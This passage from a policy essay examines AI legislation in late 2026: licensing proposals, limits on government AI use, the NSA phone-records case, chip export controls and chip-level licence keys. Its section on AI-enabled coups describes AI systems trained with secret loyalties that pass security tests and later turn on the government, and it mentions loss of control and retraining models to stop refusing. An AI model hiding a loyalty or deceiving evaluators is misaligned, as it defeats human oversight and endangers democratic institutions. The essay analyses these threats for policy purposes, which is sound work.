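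The remaining example is harder to resolve. "Loss of control" is one of the four risks, and it is close to what Patel calls autonomy risk. A model that refuses an order because its developer trained it to refuse is normally under control, but an official could argue that nobody fully controls a model with firm principles of its own. Congress could not simply drop the category, because safety researchers have a legitimate reason to worry about such models. It could, however, exclude refusals that the developer intended and disclosed.

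Patel shows that a law needs precise definitions, but the 2026 bills are already more precise than the phrases he criticised. China's chatbot standard is much closer to what he fears, because it includes an open-ended ban on anything other rules prohibit.

### The case against a licensing agency

Some critics oppose giving an agency power over releases, no matter how narrowly Congress defines that power. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". These critics suspect that a leading company wants rules it can afford and its competitors cannot. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

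Anthropic's thresholds partly address Sacks's objection, because they would exempt small companies. But a growing rival would face the full cost of the rules just as it began to compete with the leaders. The leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill gives more support to his suspicion, although there the benefit to Anthropic would come from weak rules rather than from burdens on rivals. The draft's lenient evaluators, and a blocking power that the government could hardly ever use, would benefit every large developer.

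Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 that a licensing agency would make developers ask permission to innovate, and that existing agencies and courts can deal with actual harms. The Fable and Pentagon disputes weaken his second claim, because the agencies involved already existed.

Amodei's June essay supports a better objection. He writes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that even Anthropic's voluntary safety rules can go wrong. He says 95 per cent of the effort spent on a fixed list of requirements can easily go into things that turn out to matter very little. He also complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years over a new medicine, and warns that AI will overwhelm them with applications. An agency that reviewed AI models could have the same problem, since companies release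 new versions every few months.

Amodei would avoid some of this by letting private evaluators test models under government inspection. This would be faster, but the company usually chooses and pays its evaluator. To stop companies from picking lenient ones, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones, who would be paid from a common fund. These are sensible measures against capture by companies, but they would also give officials a say in who inspects whom, which a hostile administration could abuse.

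### Blocking a model that criticises tariffs

Patel's tariff example is a good test of each proposal. Suppose a popular model tells people that the president's tariffs raise prices for American families, and the administration wants it off the market before an election. The First Amendment forbids officials from blocking the model because of what it says about tariffs, so they would need to give another reason.

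| | Anthropic's June framework | Leaked draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An agency, or a court if Congress chooses | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A new cabinet-level agency; criminal courts for prison terms |
| By what standard? | A significant risk in four areas, or a fault in the evaluation | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | Human-level ability across many tasks, or ability to disempower humanity |
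| With what review? | A fast appeal, if Congress includes it | The court decides afresh, without deference | Ordinary court review, with no special appeal in the official summary |
| Are the government's own models covered? | No, the duties are for companies | No such duty reported | Unclear, since the ban covers any "person or entity" |

Under the June framework, officials would struggle to present an opinion about tariffs as a catastrophic risk. If Congress adopted all the safeguards, officials would also need a finding of danger from the company or its evaluator. It would be simpler to attack the evaluation, because one of Anthropic's options would let the agency judge an evaluator's qualifications without fixed standards. Officials could declare the critic's evaluator unqualified and forbid the company to release new models until it found another. The existing model would probably stay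 available, but the company would lose sales to its rivals. The equal-treatment rule would help the company in court if a rival had used the same evaluator without trouble.

The November plan would also let officials block training. They could use this power against a company whose earlier models had annoyed them, though not against a particular answer about tariffs, because nobody would yet know what the new model would say. Officials would need to forecast danger, and the company would find a forecast harder to disprove than a test result. Evaluators working inside the company could testify that its plans were no riskier than those of other companies.

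The leaked draft would protect the critic best. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a model with views on trade was about to cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage through a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape, and it could not do so. But the same strict test could defeat a well-founded case against a dangerous model.

The June framework offers a possible compromise. The agency can block a model immediately in an emergency, but the order lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. This would not fully protect the tariff critic, since a two-week block just before an election might be all the administration wanted. To prevent that, Congress could allow emergency orders only after an independent evaluator has reported an imminent danger.

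The Sanders–Casar bill would give the administration the strongest basis for a charge because it includes the phrase "undermining the U.S. government." In context, the phrase describes one way of disempowering humanity, and persuasive talk about trade falls far short of that, so a careful judge would reject the charge. However, a court that read "undermining" as broadly as the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" in the Pentagon case might accept it.

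The administration might not need that phrase. If the best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, the critic's model is illegal regardless of what it says about tariffs, and so are its competitors' models. Officials could then prosecute the critic and leave friendly companies alone. The critic would have to prove that officials had singled it out for its speech, which defendants in American courts rarely do. Officials would have less room for favouritism during the initial pause, because every developer would have to stop. The danger would grow once the new agency began deciding which developers could resume. Its head would presumably be a member of the president's cabinet, and its expert board could only advise.

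Under Patel's preferred laws, the administration would have no case, since criticising a tariff is not a destructive use. But he also lists other ways a president could hurt an AI company, such as delaying permits for the power stations that data centres need, opening antitrust cases, or pressing its suppliers through their government contracts. The leaked draft would stop officials from suspending a model under other powers, but none of the proposals deals with this indirect pressure.

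## Laws to limit the government's own use of AI

The bills to block dangerous models mostly put duties on companies, but other proposals would limit the government's own use of AI. Supporters of these limits fear that AI will remove an old check on rulers, who have always needed many people to carry out their orders and could not be sure that all would obey.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

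A president who wanted to round up his opponents would need police officers, drivers, clerks and guards. Some of them might resign, work slowly or call a journalist. The border guards and the Soviet officer in Patel's argument against a power to block models are famous examples of refusal, but most refusals attract less attention.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) extends the argument from soldiers to everyone who works. He thinks elites and ordinary people have always depended on each other, and that democratic institutions rest partly on this dependence. Advanced economies built public schools, pensions and health care to prevent socialist revolution. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

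Replacing officials with copies of a single AI model could weaken this check. If an unlawful operation needs 100 officials, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. One refusal might not stop the operation, but it could expose it. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, they will tend to make the same choice, so with the same 5 per cent chance of refusal, the chance that all of them obey is about 95 per cent.

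Real officials do not decide independently. Soldiers watch each other and often join the side they expect to win, so the true difference is smaller than in the example. AI's uniformity could also help, because a model that reliably refused an unlawful order would refuse it everywhere it was used.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson also discusses in an interview, Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They think a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

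- **Replacing people.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer needs human support.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains systems to serve him in secret. Military robots might pass every security test and turn on the government after the army deploys them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the strongest models to themselves. They use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until they are powerful enough to take over.

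A law on the government's use of AI mainly addresses the first route. The second can begin inside a company before any agency buys the product, and both executives and officials can take the third.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore want both companies and governments to act. They say companies should write and enforce rules against misuse, test their systems for hidden loyalties, and give several outside bodies access to their best models. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, watch AI projects more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic works against the recommendation to use several suppliers.

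Some of these defences also create risks. Giving more bodies access to a frontier model creates more opportunities for someone to steal or misuse it. Closer government oversight would make a secret loyalty easier to find, but it would also give officials early knowledge of the capabilities that the third route requires. The argument is also a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a coup and the first route needs AI systems and robots that can replace most of an army.

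### The cost of watching every camera

Governments can carry out mass surveillance without robots if they have software that can interpret what cameras and databases already record. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that this would cost roughly $30 billion a year for the whole United States, assuming 100 million cameras and one image from each every ten seconds.

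The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Assumptions | First year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's, with prices falling tenfold a year | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million |
| 70 million cameras | $22.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $221 million |
| One image per second | $315 billion | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Prices falling only threefold a year | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

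The number of cameras matters least. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a legal brief by technology company employees that put it at about 70 million in 2018, so 100 million is plausible now. If prices fall as fast as Patel expects, a tenfold error in his estimate would delay the result by only a year. If prices fall threefold a year, the same error would delay it by about two years.

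Patel counts only the cost of feeding images into a model. The government would also have to pay for the model's output, for storage and for connections to cameras that mostly belong to shops and households. A model that raised one false alarm per million images would also produce about 860,000 false alarms a day, more than a police force could investigate. However, a government that wanted to frighten its critics might not care about accuracy.

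Written records are far cheaper to search than video, and the government already holds many of them. McKenzie notes in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. Until now, the shortage of staff to read these reports has protected the people in them better than any law has. If each report were 2,000 tokens long, processing them all with a model would cost $800 at Patel's price.

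### Amodei's four limits on the state

Amodei proposed four new limits in his June essay. They cover many of the military and security uses that the EU's AI Act exempts and leaves to national governments.

First, laws should make fully autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislation as well as to commanders. A court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate oversight.

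In March, US Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI. It would ban the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI to surveil Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). She had told officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" to guide them, as Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* reports.

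The Senate Armed Services Committee included a milder framework in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The draft leaves the controls with commanders and operators, whereas Amodei would give an outside body some control. A control held by a commander would not protect against an unlawful order from that commander.

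The draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It makes the department's testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work reliably, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Its ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon also has a gap. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, and people far above him decided whether to launch. The ban covers only the launch decision, so the military could still replace an American officer in Petrov's role with a model. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says the launch decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". That keeps a machine from starting a nuclear war but doesn't restrain a reckless president.

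Amodei's second proposal is to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by police. He accepts that democracies may need them against foreign armies, but sees no justification for using them on Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already bars the army from most domestic law enforcement. But the act does not cover the police, and Congress has allowed exceptions. The broadest lets the president send troops to suppress an insurrection.

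The Senate bills only partly fill this gap. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would limit only the Department of Defense. Its surveillance ban would cover the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of that department, but not the FBI or the immigration service. McKenzie reports that immigration agents search the Treasury's database of suspicious transactions about a million times a year.

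Third, Amodei wants to close the data-broker loophole. An agency that wants to know who attended a protest generally needs a warrant to demand location histories from a phone company, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Constitution protects them. But it can buy similar data without one from a broker that collected it through weather or shopping apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. An analyst might once have traced a few dozen of the protesters' phones to their owners' homes, but an AI system could trace all of them overnight.

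Patel is right that agencies can buy, without a warrant, a great deal of the data Americans share with companies, but the 2018 ruling shows that he goes too far in claiming the Constitution doesn't protect such data. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to stop these purchases, by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on it, and agencies could still buy the data when Amodei wrote his essay.

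Amodei's last proposal is a right to AI advice. Anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. For example, if tax inspectors use a frontier model to search a bakery's accounts for errors, the baker would be able to use an equally good model to prepare a defence. Amodei suggests basing this right on administrative procedure law, due process, or the constitutional right to a lawyer.

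Such a right would help most in ordinary disputes where both sides have the same documents, and less when the government relies on secret evidence or a classified model that it cannot share. Patel also doubts that AI can restore the balance between citizens and the state, because AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and the state starts with a monopoly on force.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

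Another approach is to build the missing check into the AI itself. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially when the agents work for a government. Soldiers already have a similar duty. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, but this does not protect a soldier who obeys a patently illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners.

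The main objection is that someone must decide what is lawful. Suppose a president orders armed drones to clear a protest. His lawyers say that the law on insurrections allows it, the state's governor disagrees, and no court has ruled. If the drones are trained to defer to the president's lawyers, they provide no check on him. If they act on their own interpretation of the law, the company that trained them in effect decides the constitutional question. If they wait for a judge, someone must bring a case in time, and a real insurrection might succeed before the court rules.

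People disagree about this even when the orders go to humans. In November 2025, Slotkin and five other members of Congress released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump called it seditious.

One option is to require the system to refuse only clearly unlawful orders, as military law does for soldiers. The system would then refuse to fire on an unarmed crowd, but a lawyer's clever argument could still get it to carry out a new kind of surveillance. A flat ban is easier to apply. If the law forbids all domestic use of autonomous weapons, neither a soldier nor a model has to decide whether a protest is an insurrection. Amodei's second proposal therefore requires much less legal judgement from a machine than a general duty to refuse unlawful orders would.

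Patel wants models to have a robust moral sense of their own, but admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". He would let companies write different principles for their models and let users choose which model to use. He thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to dictate those principles. But the government could also choose its model, and it would probably choose the most obedient one.

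An agency could also retrain a freely downloadable model to stop refusing requests, and Patel expects that by 2028 the government will be able to use such a model to watch cameras. Switching models would also let an agency avoid the limits that companies put in their contracts, such as Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and weapons. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) argues that technical safeguards and monitoring will matter more in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon than the contract language. Only a law that binds the agencies themselves would still apply after they switched to another model.

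Congress has taken these steps so far:

| Proposal | Progress in Congress |
|---|---|
| Accountability for autonomous weapons | A Senate committee approved partial rules in June 2026 |
| Ban on their domestic use | Slotkin's bill would require human authorisation for the military's lethal use; it does not cover the police |
| Closing the data-broker loophole | The House passed a bill in 2024, but the Senate did not |
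| Right to AI advice | Not part of Slotkin's bill or the committee's rules |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | The committee's rules would require weapons to operate within the law, but not to refuse orders |

The committee's rules have gone furthest this year. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong limits in the final defence bill, which lawmakers had not finished by early December. The administration has meanwhile moved towards faster adoption. A presidential memorandum in June replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy, and ordered the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An administration can change such a policy without Congress, which it could not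 do with a statute.

### The NSA's phone-records programme

These laws would help only if the government obeyed them. The Pentagon told Anthropic that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) describes a puzzle. If such surveillance is illegal, a contract for "any lawful purpose" already excludes it, and the two sides had little to fight about. Patel answers that a government can interpret the law in its own way and keep its interpretation secret, as the NSA did with phone records.

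Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret court that heard only the government's side used this section to order phone companies to give the NSA their customers' call records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because some part of it might help a future investigation. The NSA missed many mobile calls, so Patel's description of the collection as "literally every phone record in America" is an overstatement.

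The NSA broke the secret court's rules. Its automatic checks were supposed to compare new records only with numbers it had good reason to suspect. In 2009 the court learned that fewer than 2,000 of the nearly 18,000 numbers on the agency's alert list met that standard. The judge tightened the controls but let the programme continue.

Few outsiders could object. Two senators warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented them from describing it. In March 2013 one of them, Ron Wyden, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and added, "Not wittingly". A month earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was intercepting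 their messages.

In June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the secret court orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The order applied to part of the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the programme affected it, and it sued. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, because the word "relevant" could not cover everyone's calls. The judges did not decide whether the programme was also unconstitutional.

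Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the following month. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA now needed a court's approval to request records linked to a particular suspect. The act also let outside lawyers argue before the secret court in important cases. The NSA ended the bulk programme that November. In 2018 it announced that, under the new system, phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and that it was deleting the records it had collected since 2015. It later stopped using that system.

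Sceptics about legal limits can point out that the programme ran under court orders for seven years before the public learned of it. A court, congressional committees and the agency's own lawyers all knew about it, and none stopped it. A leak that the government treated as a crime finally exposed it. Supporters can reply that the law worked once people could see what the government was doing. Judges had a statute to apply, Congress tightened it, and the NSA shut the programme down.

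The supporters are right that the statute mattered, because without it the judges would have had to rule on a harder constitutional question. But the case also shows how much a limit on secret activity depends on outsiders finding out about violations. AI could make that less likely. Snowden was one of many people with access to the NSA's files, and a surveillance programme run mostly by AI would need far fewer people. A law limiting government AI would therefore need another way for outsiders to learn of violations, such as logs that the agency cannot alter and inspectors who do not work for it.

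The government can also get around a ban on one method by using another. In January 2024 the NSA confirmed that it was buying some records of Americans' internet use without warrants. The Freedom Act does not prevent such purchases, which is one reason the data-broker loophole matters.

Congress can make surveillance powers expire so that agencies have to justify renewing them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026. Critics object that agencies can also search the collected messages for Americans' communications, and *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) called for a warrant requirement before any renewal. But the lapse did not stop the collection. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a court approves the collection a year at a time, and that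 companies must keep handing over messages until the current approval runs out.

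## Chip export controls: a national law with effects abroad

Most AI laws have little force abroad. US export controls on advanced chips are the main exception, because officials in Washington can use them to limit how much computing power a company in Beijing rents from a data centre in Indonesia. The controls also give those officials wide discretion, and they used export control law against an American company when they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

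### Why chips extend the reach of US law

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Averaging 40 per cent of that speed, about 3,200 of these chips would take three months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this concentration makes chips easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect, sellers can refuse buyers, and regulators can count computing operations.

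The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to ship an advanced chip from Taiwan to China, even if the chip never enters the United States.

### The controls in force

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but the rules have not tightened steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may then have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent had needed a licence all along. But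 Holland & Knight (2026) note that the guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using their chips until further notice, without defining "bona fide".

BIS had meanwhile loosened another rule. Since January 2026 it has reviewed sales of the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions include sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote users.

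The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

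The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H200s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power at one site to run a modest service, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

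An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between data centres linked into one network. A Chinese company could still rent a little capacity from each of several unconnected operators, although slow connections would make it hard to train one model across them. Data centres that already exceed the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

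The executive made this rule alone. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule took effect on the day of publication, two months before the deadline for public comments. Companies that lose business will find it hard to challenge the rule, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions.

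### Stricter measures before Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would write stricter controls into law: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to put all three into the annual defence bill. The Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would press allies to adopt the same controls. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location.

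*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes three chip measures, on 8 December, and that the House could vote on it within days. Such a law would restrict the president as well as China, because he could no longer loosen the controls so easily in return for something else.

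### Smuggling and rented computing

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. On 1 December, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang gave lawmakers a closed-door interview. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some of Nvidia's chips had gone to China, after previously denying it.

The interview partly concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026), Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold it. Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, without a formal warning from the government. BIS can warn a company through an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before supplying a particular customer. A Republican senator has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. Even the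 chairman of the committee that oversees export controls apparently did not know how officials had used this power.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has reportedly used several routes:

- In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).
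- Documents show it renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, reports Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, this would be 256 chips, far too few to train a frontier model quickly.
- It also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped it in the week that BIS announced the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

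At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, several times the new limit. The cancellation is good evidence that the controls work on companies that trade openly. A US rule changed a contract between a Chinese laboratory and an Indonesian data centre within days, whereas nobody has yet shown that the EU's AI Act has changed how a foreign laboratory trains its models.

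### What Chinese laboratories expect to lose

Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement and American laboratories kept releasing every six months, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. The loss could be smaller if Moonshot put more work into each release. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

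Chips are only part of the cause. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models three or four times larger.

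Chip controls cannot stop distillation, which depends more on access to a rival model's answers than on a large computing cluster. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese documents that found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to make up for the shortage of chips.

### China's own chips

The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Experts in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter restrictions to limit supply in the short term but add to Beijing's incentive to develop advanced ones. Their forecast does not show how much faster Chinese factories have progressed. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the US controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some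 Nvidia chips that US law still allowed. China would therefore probably keep trying to replace Nvidia even if Washington lifted every restriction.

The controls may still have sped up China's effort to make its own chips, since a Chinese laboratory that can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants has little reason to use weaker local ones. Selling H200s to China takes customers away from Chinese chipmakers, but also gives China more computing power now. The better policy depends on how soon the most dangerous models arrive. If they are two years away, denying China chips for those two years matters more than slowing a Chinese chip industry that would take ten years to mature.

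### More time for safety, or an American advantage?

Supporters say the controls allow more time for safety work. A laboratory with a year's lead can spend a few months on safety tests without falling behind, while one with a lead of a few weeks may be unwilling to. The controls may also keep a later agreement possible, because AI development is easier to monitor while a handful of companies supply all the advanced chips. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking. Devices that measure computation inside a chip would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, so general use is about five and a half to eight years away. If the controls push China to build a separate supply chain before then, they would make monitoring harder and undermine one of the best arguments for them.

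Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and the rules give it grounds for this view. The November rule limits customers by nationality. An American company can fill a Malaysian data centre with Blackwell chips and train a dangerous model there, while a careful Chinese company needs a licence for a small fraction of that capacity. Chinese companies cannot become exempt by submitting to safety tests.

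The United States has also relaxed its controls in exchange for concessions and revenue. In November 2025, it suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The following month, President Trump said that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from sales of H200 chips to China. The government would probably not have agreed to this if it thought the chips too dangerous for a rival to have.

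Both views can be partly right. The controls can give American laboratories time for safety work even if officials adopted them to win a race, but no US law requires laboratories to use the time that way. China has little reason to believe that a limit proposed by Washington would bind both countries equally. In the two-state example, China would be less confident of American restraint and so more likely to race. The United States could make its safety argument more credible by offering chips to any country whose laboratories accepted the same tests and limits as American ones.

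### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed something close to this in his June essay, though with political conditions. Democracies would form a coalition that freely shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and share AI's economic benefits. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like his proposed limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually will.

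He thinks the stakes justify excluding adversaries. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI also makes repression permanent, it matters a great deal which governments get it first.

The coalition would address the reach objection better than US law alone, because a company could not avoid the controls by buying from Dutch, Japanese or South Korean suppliers. But it would do little about the abuse objection. Amodei says each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs", which leaves open who would act if a leading member broke the rules against repression. If a future American president used autonomous weapons against protesters, the Netherlands could in theory stop ASML from supplying factories in the United States, but it depends on the United States for its defence. A small member that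 used such weapons against protesters could lose its chip supply within weeks.

The United States itself does not yet meet the standard, since Congress has not passed the limits Amodei wants. He could reply that the promise of chips would give governments a reason to adopt such limits, as the prospect of EU membership led candidate countries to reform their courts. But the EU has found it much harder to discipline members than applicants, and the United States would be a founding member that controls much of the chip supply.

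China would have to give up much of its system of political control to join the coalition, so its leaders would probably see the offer as permanent exclusion. A narrower coalition that asked only for safety tests and limits on dangerous training would be easier for China to accept, but it would not help Chinese dissidents.

### Who holds the keys to a chip

An export control applies when a chip changes hands or use, and officials may struggle to find out what happens to it afterwards. Some researchers want to build the control into the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks that check for a licence. The process would work roughly as follows:

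1. The licensing authority grants an allowance of computation and signs the licence with a secret digital key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its permanent memory.
3. Each block deducts the computation it authorises from the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case around the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. Neither design has a working prototype. Nvidia's chips already count operations, but these counters are for finding faults, and an owner with access to the chip's basic software might be able to falsify the counts.

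If such chips worked, whoever held the secret key could shut down a data centre anywhere by declining to renew its licence. A government could use this power to stop a dangerous training run, but also to cut off an ally during a trade dispute or a domestic company that had criticised the president. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's order while its computers kept running, but a company whose chips had stopped might go bankrupt before a judge heard the case. The key holder could give its own army an unlimited licence, which would build a national-security exemption into the hardware. Officials could also learn from usage records which companies were training large models and when. Because the public key would be in permanent memory, a later and less scrupulous government would inherit power over every chip already sold.

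Dividing the key among several holders would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also have a drawback. For example, there could be five holders, with a set number of signatures needed for each licence.

| Signatures needed | Holders who could together approve a dangerous run | Holders who would all have to refuse to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
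| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes a dangerous run harder to approve, but makes it easier for a few key holders to shut down a legitimate user. If three of the five holders must sign, doing either takes a majority. That only helps if the holders are independent. If the United States and two close allies held three of the keys, they could license themselves and refuse everyone else. Longer licences would give a company time to go to court, but would also let a dangerous run continue for longer.

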